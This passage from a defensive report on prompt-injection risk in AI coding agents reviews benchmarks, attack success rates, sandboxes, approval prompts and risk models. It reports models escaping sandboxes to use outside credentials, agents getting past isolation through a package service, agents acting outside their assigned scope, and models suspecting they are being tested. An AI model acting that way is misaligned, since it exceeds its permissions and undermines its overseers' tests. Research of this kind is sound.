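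Correlation also inflates the results of tests that do find successful attacks. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same small model and 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. They then retrained the model on each tool's attacks separately and attacked it in three new ways.

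The model trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst case, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other model. Eight tasks is a small difference, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. According to Help Net Security, the researchers attribute the pattern to tools rewording the same trick once they find one that works. The tools had checks to force variety, but those checks compared wording, and RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters. A vendor that advertises thousands of successful test attacks may therefore have found only a few techniques.

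### Older benchmarks and the "over 85%" figure

AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks with planted injections, was for some time the usual test of a defence. Testing with ready-made attacks on AgentDojo now reveals little about how an agent would withstand a persistent attacker. These attacks succeeded against agents trained with PIPETTE less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of a different set of 40 tasks. The researchers had picked those tasks because simple attacks worked on them when the model had no defence, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the second is more relevant to anyone facing a patient attacker.

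RedCode, another early benchmark, tests whether an agent will run or write code that is already known to be risky. According to Rashidi, its developers tested 19 models on more than 4,000 cases in Python and Bash. The agents refused risky operating-system commands more often than code with subtle bugs. RedCode measures judgment about code, so an agent could do well on it and still follow a malicious instruction in a README.

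The most widely repeated figure for coding agents is an attack success rate of "over 85%". It comes from *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a January 2026 review, and refers to adaptive attacks on defences described in the research literature. It supports the claim that defences which stop fixed attacks often fail against an attacker who adjusts to them. It doesn't measure how often real attacks succeed, or how often attacks succeed against any particular product. The experiments behind a review differ in their models, attempt limits and definitions of success, so no single probability can summarise them. The figure also predates all the models in the next table.

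### Current results

Published success rates for attacks on coding tasks are low. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that adaptive attacks on these tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario. As the invented example of 50 scenarios showed, the number of broken scenarios behind a rate like 0.41% can vary widely, depending on whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios.

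Opus 4.6 had scored 0% in February, but the developer may have strengthened the attacks before testing Opus 4.8, so the difference doesn't show that Opus became easier to attack. Scores from different system cards are comparable only if the test stayed the same.

The newest independent comparison is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, resisted injection best. Attackers compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic's models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was compromised most often, at 94.3%.

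| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, safeguards off | 200 | 0% | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's mixed benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
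| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's mixed benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% | Gray Swan, December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.5% | Gray Swan, December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% | Gray Swan, December 2026 |

The Gemini results differ depending on who reported them. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) gives Google's own figures on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, with an attack success rate of 0.7% for Argon and zero for Carbon. In the tracker, Carbon did slightly worse than Argon, with a rate of 2.5%. Google may have allowed fewer attempts, or Gray Swan may have added stronger attacks since. Either would be enough to explain the difference between Carbon's two results. PromptArmor also reports successful attacks on Carbon in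 its office tasks, so Google's zero is not a reliable measure of Carbon's resistance.

Gray Swan has some conflict of interest because it also does private evaluations for AI developers. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full control of the findings and publishes the results for others to check. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model then came last on injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have biased those results in Nvidia's favor.

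In OpenAI's results, a model's resistance depends on how the attack reaches it. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, which arrive in the conversation, but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. Indirect injections therefore succeeded almost 300 times as often (2.87% against 0.01%). TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation. A coding agent mostly faces indirect injections, so a company choosing one should ignore the direct-injection score.

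Safeguards outside the model can greatly reduce the attack success rate, at least against known attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's browser tests, injection succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 without auto mode and never with it. Sonnet 5, another Claude model, did better than Opus 5 without auto mode, at 0.93%. Rehberger's attack on auto mode in Claude Code is a good reason not to assume the zero rate also applies to coding.

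Small differences between the leading models probably mean little. In Anthropic's July comparison, Mythos 5 scored 2.6% on Gray Swan's benchmark and Fable 5 scored 2.8%, although Anthropic treats agentic safety results for one as applying to the other. The much larger gap between 2% and 94% is a concern for anyone who runs an agent on an open-weight model.

### Models that suspect a test

All these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, which is becoming harder to defend. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

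*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI found more signs of the same awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Gemini 4 Argon*, his review of Google's safety report, notes a large increase in Argon too. It also notes Google's statement that the model resisted injections "in most test scenarios".

A model that suspects it is being tested may treat every odd sentence in a file as an attack, then follow a similar sentence in a real project where nothing makes it suspicious. Nobody has shown how much this affects injection scores. OpenAI warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and the same caution applies to injection tests. Testers can reduce the problem by using copies of real repositories and ordinary requests,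 which a test needs anyway to be relevant.

### Measures from the action log

A benchmark covers situations that a tester thought of. A company can also measure its agents at work, using logs of their actions. Dehghantanha proposes several measures for this, three of which suit a coding agent well.

In its simplest form, an unsafe action rate is the share of an agent's actions that break a security rule. If the agent in the failing-test example makes 40 tool calls, and one reads the developer's SSH key while another sends it to a stranger, the rate is 5%. In a session of 400 calls, the same two actions would do the same damage, but the rate would be 0.5%. A company should therefore also count the sessions that contain any unsafe action. It also needs a clear rule for what is unsafe, because an agent may need to read a key to deploy a program.

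Privilege escalation distance is the number of steps between what an attacker controls and an effect that needs greater privileges. In an agent with an open shell, the distance from a README to the developer's SSH key may be a single tool call. The chain of OpenClaw flaws described earlier was longer because the attacker first had to obtain a token. A longer distance gives defenders more places to interrupt an attack. But steps differ greatly in difficulty, so three easy steps may protect less than one hard one. The measure is therefore best for comparing two versions of the same system.

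Time to contain is the time from the start of an attack until the attacker can do no more harm. People can easily end this measurement too early. For example, Cline's maintainers removed their faulty job within 30 minutes, but eight days later someone used a publishing token the maintainers had missed to release a tampered package.

These measures reflect real use, including attacks that no benchmark contains, and they can reveal a near miss before anyone suffers harm. Their main weakness is that a harness logs the command it ran but not necessarily what the resulting program did, so the company also needs records from the operating system and the network. A log that shows no incidents is also not evidence of resistance if nobody attacked the agent that month.

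### Actions that nobody requested

An agent can also exceed its task without any attacker. Rashidi cites a test of how often agents take well-meant actions outside the task, such as changing something the user never mentioned. The test had 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code went out of scope in 0.0% of runs when the request stated what was in scope, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement.

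The second figure better reflects ordinary work, because people rarely list what an agent must leave alone. The first mainly shows that Claude Code could follow a written limit. That is encouraging for developers willing to write one, though a stated limit may also lead the model to suspect that somebody is checking.

The result matters for attack tests too. If an agent strays outside its task in 17% of runs when nobody is attacking, a tester who counts every stray action as a successful injection will overstate the attack's effect. The remedy is a control group, in which the agent does the same tasks without the planted text:

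effect of the attack = rate with planted text − rate without it

Attackers can also exploit an agent's initiative. Rehberger's attack succeeded because Claude Code chose its own way around an obstacle, and each step looked like a sensible part of the job. A benchmark that scores only whether agents obey planted instructions would miss such attacks.

Anthropic's own test of unrequested actions is much harsher. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox for more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Sonnet 5.5 did so in 5.1%. Every scenario strongly tempted the models to escape, so these rates should be higher than in everyday coding. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, but Mythos 5.2 was also one of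 the two models that most often suspected a test.

### Evidence from a hacking contest

The Pwn2Own contest in Berlin produced a different kind of evidence. Its organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, pays people who can break into current products and added a category for coding agents in 2026.

The contest entry rules quoted by Rashidi come close to the definition of a sound test. The agent had to "interact with a contestant-controlled resource", such as a web page, a repository or a media file, during a common use of the product. The contestant had to exploit a vulnerability in the agent to cross a security boundary. Bad model output alone didn't count, nor did attacks that needed an unsafe mode.

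One entrant won $40,000 for exploiting a single bug in how Codex neutralised special characters in its input. Two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws that someone had already reported to the vendor, which the judges call collisions. The contest, which had many other categories, paid $1,298,250 in total for 47 previously unknown flaws.

A successful contest entry proves that a skilled attacker could take over that version of the product in ordinary use. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark success, because contestants attack the real product and have a financial reason to find any method that works. But a contest can't produce an attack success rate. Nobody records how many people looked for a flaw and gave up, or how many weeks the winners spent. Contestants also choose their targets, so two successes against Cursor and one against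 Codex don't show that Cursor is easier to break.

Repeated collisions, where people working separately find the same flaw, probably mean that fewer easy flaws are left to find, just as a biologist who keeps catching fish she has already tagged concludes that the pond holds few fish. The contest had too few entries to support an estimate of how many flaws remain. If two researchers can find a flaw independently, a criminal could also find it before the vendor fixes it.

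The contest's rules leave out some of the risk that users face. Many attacks in the earlier sections needed only a model that followed hostile text and a user who had given it broad permissions, and the contest would have rejected some of them. The rules exclude the kind of mode that runs without approval prompts, so the results don't show how easily someone could attack developers who turn those prompts off to save time.

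## How much do approvals, sandboxes and access limits help?

If the project with the failing test is hostile, text in its README could lead the agent to send the developer's SSH key to a stranger. A malicious library could read the same key when the agent runs the tests. A planted comment could lead the agent to put a back door into the fix. Even without an attacker, the agent could delete files the developer needs.

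| Defence | README text asks for the key | A library steals the key during the tests | A back door enters the fix | The agent deletes files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Helps if she spots the command | No, she sees only the test command | Helps if she reads the edit | Helps if the command makes it clear |
| Sandbox for files and network | Yes, if it hides the key or blocks the stranger's server | Yes, on the same condition | No, the agent has to edit the project | Protects files outside the project |
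| Narrow, expiring credentials | Limits what the key opens | Limits what the key opens | Can keep the fix off the main branch | No |
| Separating reading from acting | Yes, if the model that reads the README has no shell | No | Partly | No |
| Reversible changes | No | No | Helps if she spots it in the final review | Yes |

The table shows what each defence stops if it works as designed, but approvals and sandboxes have had security flaws of their own. Even without such flaws, no single defence stops all four. The back door is especially hard to stop because editing the project is the agent's job.

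### Approval prompts

Approval prompts work only if people read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts they see. Most commands are harmless, so that rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. The company also tested attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

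Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. That could explain the low overall figure, but it less easily explains the decline over a session.

People do reject an agent's proposals when the approval prompt gives them enough information to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A prompt for a single command is often much less informative, because it shows the command but not its effects. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of their 290 misuse reports, and that 80 of the reports involved actions the user had approved automatically.

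Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier (a second model) reviews actions before they run. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

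The classifier can also miss attacks. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Rehberger's attack, described earlier, got past auto mode in most of his attempts.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a command can do even if nobody has noticed that the command is dangerous. *Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo that could run shell commands was given 95 malicious tasks. The model complied with 90 of them, and 76 of the resulting attacks (80% of all the tasks) worked on an unprotected machine. Attacks on confidentiality worked most often, in 24 of 25 tasks.

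When He and colleagues ran the agent in a Docker container, none of the attacks succeeded. This suggests that a container can protect a computer even when the model barely resists attacks. But they didn't measure how much ordinary work the container prevented, so a container that blocked everything would have scored just as well.

A coding agent's sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic explains that without network limits, an agent influenced by an attacker could send out the user's SSH key, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and reach the network. Even with both limits, Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can leak whatever it can read, and one with write access to a project can alter its code.

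Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the file tools, tool servers and hooks run outside it. If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code normally runs commands unsandboxed. The agent can also request to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and in auto mode the classifier approves or denies the request. A strict setting blocks these reruns.

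Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine closes most of these gaps. Cloud agents often work this way. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Codex-style systems in which each task has its own copy of the files and its own network restrictions.

### Defaults in current products

Zhong and colleagues compared the default protections of six products in early 2026.

| Product | Built-in tools on files outside the project | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
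|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask first | About 150 | Off |
| Codex CLI | Ask before reading, refuse to write | 120 | On, with reruns outside it |
| Cursor | Allow | None | On, with reruns outside it |
| Gemini CLI | Refuse | 75 | Off |
| OpenCode | Ask first | 10 | None |
| VS Code Copilot | Refuse | 122 | Off |

A refusal in the first column doesn't apply to the shell, so it offers less protection than it appears to. In 77 of the misuse reports, restrictions on the built-in tools didn't cover the same action when it was done through a shell command.

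Claude Code's earlier default, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, was to ask for approval before every file write and shell command. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August. Anthropic's current documentation says that from version 2.1.283, new sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, unless a setting overrides it. It also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises people to keep reviewing sensitive operations.

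Codex had its own automatic reviewer by July, and Google has retired Gemini CLI. The other rows may be out of date too, so a company should check the version it runs.

Claude Code has recently tightened two defaults. A project's own settings file can no longer start a session in auto mode or in the mode that skips approvals. Since version 2.1.302, unattended runs with no chosen mode refuse any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance. This second change matters for automated jobs that read issues filed by strangers.

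### Narrow credentials and checks on each action

An agent can use a credential without being able to read it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code keeps the user's real GitHub token outside the sandbox. The agent gets a limited credential that works only with a proxy, a program that relays its requests to GitHub. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is pushing code only to the permitted branch and then adds the real token. An attacker who took over the agent could still push bad code to that branch, but couldn't steal the token and use it elsewhere.

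An expiry time limits how long a stolen credential works. If Cline's publishing token had expired after an hour, the thief could not have used it days later to release the tampered package. PORTICO, a research system that Rashidi describes, goes further and withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends.

A program can also check each tool call against a written policy before the harness carries it out. The Open Agent Passport does this with a signed list of what an agent may do. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested it in a public contest where entrants tried to talk an AI banking agent into transferring money. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a strict one.

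This result is weaker evidence than it seems. The permissive policy allowed payments to anyone, so the successful attacks under it broke no rule. The strict policy allowed no payments, so any working check would have blocked every attempt. Entrants also chose which level to attack. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system.

A September follow-up, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), was a much better test. It replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest on 14 models, with and without the check. Three of the policies allowed payments to some recipients but not others. Under these policies, the models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs (0.18%) without the check and none in 69,297 runs with it. With the check in place, 25,370 payments to permitted recipients still went through.

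Two of the 790 contest sessions behind those totals produced half of the forbidden transfers, so the attacks were less varied than the totals suggest. Counting each session as one observation, Uchibeke puts the upper bound on the failure rate with the check in place at 0.38%.

A shell is harder to control this way than a payment tool because a policy can list permitted recipients but not everything a test suite might do once it starts. Uchibeke says the results are not evidence about code execution. The check also can't detect whether the user wanted a permitted payment.

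### Separating reading from acting

Kim and colleagues note that using separate models for planning and acting allows finer security boundaries. In the failing-test task, a model with no tools could read the README and report only which of three standard test commands the project uses. A second model with shell access would see that answer but not the README. Hostile text in the README could still make the first model report the wrong command, but only one of those three.

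Other designs track where data came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses CaMeL, in which a model writes a plan and an ordinary program carries it out and enforces a policy. In information-flow control, the system labels each piece of data with its source and restricts where that data can go. For example, it could block the agent from sending anything derived from the SSH key to an outside server.

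Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so to be safe, the system has to give the output every label that was on the input. After the agent has read a few files, everything it writes carries so many labels that the policy either blocks useful work or needs exceptions.

Strict separation works poorly for debugging because each edit depends on the test output. It works better for sorting public issues, where the answer can usually be a label from a fixed list.

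### Undoing changes

A system that can undo changes doesn't need to predict which commands are dangerous. After studying the misuse reports, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files. In the harmful cases where they could judge recovery, 40% of the victims had permanently lost something.

YoloFS holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, it shows the agent which files changed, and the agent can return to an earlier state. Reading a secret can't be undone, so if a library's build script tries to open the SSH key, YoloFS pauses the script and asks the user whether to allow access to that file.

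The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job, such as when a deployment script deleted the source folder. The user could still have rejected those changes. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks.

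Those results may be better than a developer would see in practice. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. The agent failed when the damage looked like part of the task, and an attacker would try to make it look that way. No real users reviewed the three remaining cases, so the experiment doesn't show how often a person would have caught them.

On 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS reduced how often Claude Code interrupted the user from an average of 0.9 to 0.4 times per task, with a success rate of 99%, compared with 98% without YoloFS. Codex also averaged 0.4 interruptions and completed every task, so YoloFS's advantage was over products that ask the user more often.

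YoloFS can't recall an email or reverse a change to an outside database. Leaks made up 17% of the harmful cases in the misuse study, and for those, what the agent is allowed to read matters more than whether its actions can be undone.

### Blocked work and badly written policies

Strict limits can make people less safe if they respond by turning the limits off. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox did not suit the work, including some where it blocked test suites and builds. In another report, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

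Automatic review can block legitimate work too. By default, Claude Code's classifier treats only the project folder and the repository's configured remote copies as trusted, so Anthropic says it may block a push to a company's own code-hosting account until someone adds that account to the settings. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't separate harmful actions from legitimate ones.

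People also write policies that allow more than they intend. In June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program to run, which in practice allows almost any action. Auto mode ignores rules that broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals bypassed.

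Lists of forbidden commands have the opposite weakness, because whoever writes them has to anticipate every command that should be blocked. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a study that used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. Rashidi also found that none of the enforcement systems he reviewed deals with mistakes by the person who writes the policy.

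### Why the results are hard to compare

The BashAgent experiment by He and colleagues, the Passport contest and the YoloFS tests each report a large improvement. Their results can't be used to rank the three defences, because one study counted malicious commands, another payments, and the third accidental damage.

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers, including five on isolation and six on access control. None of those 11 compared an isolation system with an access-control system on the same attacks. The researchers generally tested their defences on attacks they had designed themselves, so a perfect score may only mean that they built the defence with those attacks in mind.

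*AgentWorm* (2026) shows that test results depend on the choice of attacks. It tested two of OpenClaw's protections, a list of permitted commands and a complete ban on the shell. They performed identically because all three attacks used commands that weren't on the list. An attack that used only permitted commands would have got past the list but not the ban.

A useful shared test would run the same attacks and ordinary tasks against each defence, alone and combined with others, and let the attackers adapt. Rashidi suggests ShellSieve's collection of bypasses as a ready-made test for access-control systems.

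### Would a better model make these limits unnecessary?

People who think better training will be enough now have good evidence. The outside test of auto mode described earlier also covered sessions with approvals bypassed and no other safeguards. In those sessions, attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time, even with Codex's automatic reviewer turned on.

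Another, more general argument is that outside limits may mostly slow the model down if it is a better judge than a person or a fixed rule. A rule can't account for whether a user wants her code on a public website, but a model can often infer this from her request. People approve almost every prompt, write faulty policies and turn off sandboxes that get in their way.

The test doesn't support going that far. Its designers optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the current one. If the 0.09% covers three models with 720 attempts each, it represents two successes, which is too few to tell us much about rarer failures. Injection is also only part of the problem, since the model's own mistakes contributed to many of the misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

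The malicious library is a stronger objection because the attack doesn't have to fool the model. The developer asks for the tests, the agent correctly runs them, and the library steals the key. A better model might inspect the library first, but it can't read every dependency before every test, and some come only as compiled programs. A sandbox that hides the key prevents the theft even when neither the model nor the developer suspects the library.

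Another objection is that capable models will eventually break out of any sandbox. In the OpenAI incident mentioned earlier, the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that they got around both restrictions through a shared package-download service. The paper attributes the escape to incomplete limits, since the service could contact the internet for the agents and let them leave data for one another.

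That diagnosis is persuasive, but it requires defenders to find every such route before an increasingly capable model does. External limits do have one advantage over training, which is that if enforcement works, making a policy stricter never permits something it previously blocked, whereas retraining a model can fix one behavior and worsen another.

For the failing-test task, it makes sense to run the agent in a container without the developer's keys, limit network access to the sites that supply libraries, and have her read the changes before she shares them. With a well-trained model, each of these limits is less likely to be needed. The connection to the library sites would still need monitoring, since a package service was the way out in OpenAI's case.

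## How can the risk of a deployed agent be estimated?

A company that has put its agents in containers and limited their network access still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For that it needs a rough idea of how often attackers will succeed and what each success will cost:

expected loss per month = sessions per month × chance that a session meets an attack × chance that the attack succeeds × average loss per success

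Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a month, 1 in 5,000 of them encounters hostile text, and 2% of those attacks succeed (these numbers are invented). The company can then expect two attacks a month and 0.04 compromises a month, or about one compromise every 25 months. If the average compromise costs $50,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a month.

The company would have one compromise every 25 months on average, but the time between compromises would vary. The chance of at least one in a given year is about 38%, and the chance of none in 25 months is more than one in three.

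| Change to the invented example | Compromises per month | One in about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 25 months |
| 50,000 sessions a month | 0.2 | 5 months |
| 0.4% of attacks succeed | 0.008 | 10 years |
| 1 in 500 sessions meets an attack | 0.4 | 2.5 months |
| 1 in 50,000 sessions meets an attack | 0.004 | 21 years |
| A sandbox stops 90% of key thefts, which are half of all successful attacks | 0.022 | 45 months |

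The sandbox stops 90% of key thefts but only 45% of all attacks, because it does nothing about the other half, such as back doors in the code. A second control that also stops 90% of key thefts would leave 1% of them if the two controls fail independently, but 10% if both fail against the same attacks.

The attack success rate can come from tests of the same model, harness and settings, but none of the studies described so far measured how often ordinary sessions encounter hostile text. If a company can only place that frequency between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50,000 sessions, its risk estimate will also span a factor of 100, from one compromise every few months to one every two decades.

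Better attack tests would barely narrow the range of the risk estimate. If the encounter rate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction and the success rate by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 11. Knowing the success rate exactly would only reduce that to a factor of ten.

A single encounter rate can also obscure which sessions carry the most risk. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 sessions run on developers' laptops and encounter an attack 1 time in 50,000, while the other 100 sort public issues and encounter one 1 time in 50. The overall rate is still close to 1 in 5,000, but 1% of the sessions account for 91% of the attacks. Removing credentials from those 100 sessions would reduce risk far more than a small improvement across all sessions.

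### FAIR

Security teams already use a similar calculation, called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk the way an insurer would. FAIR divides risk into threat event frequency, vulnerability and loss magnitude. In the example, the threat event frequency is two attacks a month and the vulnerability is 2%. FAIR uses "vulnerability" to mean the chance that an attack succeeds, not a particular flaw.

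Analysts who use FAIR give each factor a range of possible values instead of a single number. In a method called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a range of possible losses, with a probability for each part of the range.

Using a range instead of a single estimate can change the answer as well as show how uncertain it is. Suppose the company's middle estimate is still that 1 session in 5,000 encounters an attack, and it is 90% confident that the true figure is between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50,000. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average encounter rate is about 2.7 times the middle estimate, because the high values raise the average more than the low values reduce it. The expected number of compromises rises from 0.04 to 0.11 a month, or about one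 every nine months.

Jackson and colleagues note that FAIR and similar methods assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly. If attacks suddenly become cheaper, last year's encounter rate will be too low. They add that some FAIR-style models treat factors as independent or nearly so, though in practice one may depend on another.

That matters for agents because skilled attackers are likely to have better attacks and to pick more valuable targets. In another invented example, 99% of attacks are crude, succeed 1% of the time and cost $10,000 when they do. The other 1% are skilled, succeed half the time and cost $10 million. Multiplying the average success rate by the average cost gives about $1,600 per attack, but the true average is about $50,000. Bayesian networks, which model how each factor depends on others, can represent this relationship. They need more estimates from experts,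 though, and Jackson and colleagues say well-calibrated estimates are hard to get.

### What an agent could damage

Few companies have enough incidents to estimate an average loss, but they can compare how much harm different set-ups would allow. Manadhata and Wing, whose definition of an attack surface appeared earlier, weight each part of the surface by a ratio:

contribution = damage potential ÷ attacker's effort

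One metric rates each method in a program by its privilege, which indicates the damage potential, and by the access rights an attacker needs to use it, which indicate the effort. *Security Bulletins* describes tests of this metric on two mail servers and two file-transfer programs, with a survey of experts as one check. The metric is meant for comparing similar systems, since someone has to choose numbers for each privilege and access right.

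An agent that sorts public issues and has an open shell does badly on both parts of the ratio, because an attack takes almost no effort and the shell has all the rights of the agent's account. A company can improve the ratio by accepting issues only from known accounts or by giving the agent's account fewer rights.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes a simpler measure, the number of risky tools the model can see at each step. It also gives a weighted version. Tools that only read score 0, tools that make reversible changes to the user's own data score 1, and tools that move money or have effects that are irreversible or visible to outsiders score 4. Doubtful cases get the higher score. Iyer and Babu say 4 is the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk action outweigh two medium ones, but 3 would also do this, so the exact totals mean little.

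The table applies these rules to two configurations of the agent that fixes the failing test.

| Tool | On the developer's laptop | In a restricted container |
|---|---|---|
| Read project files | 0 | 0 |
| Edit project files | 1 | 1 |
| Run commands | 4 | 1 |
| Push code to the shared repository | 4 | Hidden until she approves the fix, then 4 |
| Publish a package | 4 | Not available |
| Total | 13 | 2 while working, 6 after approval |

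The container is safer, but the laptop's shell can also push code and publish packages if the developer's credentials are on the machine. Removing the separate tools for those two tasks would then lower the laptop's score from 13 to 5, below the container's final score, without reducing what the agent can do. For an agent with a shell, it makes more sense to score the effects it can cause than the tools on its list. Iyer and Babu also acknowledge that their scores don't account for combinations of tools. A tool that reads secrets and a tool that fetches web pages may each be harmless until an agent uses them together.

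*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that analyse databases. It measured blast radius directly, by recording how far successful attacks spread, on a scale from BR0 to BR4. The percentages below are for 150 attempts to hijack each of two open-source agents.

| Level | How far the effect reaches | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR0 | Nowhere | 76.0% | 59.3% |
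| BR1 | The current response | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| BR2 | Later turns in the session | 8.0% | 18.7% |
| BR3 | The agent's container or sandbox | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| BR4 | The host computer, the network or files outside the workspace | 9.3% | 0.0% |

The BR levels only rank outcomes by severity, and BR4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as BR2, so averaging them can mislead. The average level is 0.60 for DataInterpreter and 0.82 for DB-GPT, which makes DB-GPT look more dangerous. But DB-GPT runs code in a Docker container, and no attack escaped it, while 14 of the 150 attempts on DataInterpreter reached the host or beyond. DataInterpreter stopped more attacks mostly because it often failed to connect to the database.

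The scale also fits coding agents imperfectly. A back door written into the project's code would get a low level at first because it is inside the workspace, even if thousands of people later ran it. At the high end, BR4 covers both a stray file in a home directory and the loss of a company's most valuable keys.

### AIVSS

OWASP, the software security foundation, is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for agents. An analyst gives a flaw a CVSS severity score and then rates the agent on ten factors, including how much it does without approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it remembers earlier sessions. Each factor is rated 0, 0.5 or 1, so the ten ratings add up to a total between 0 and 10.

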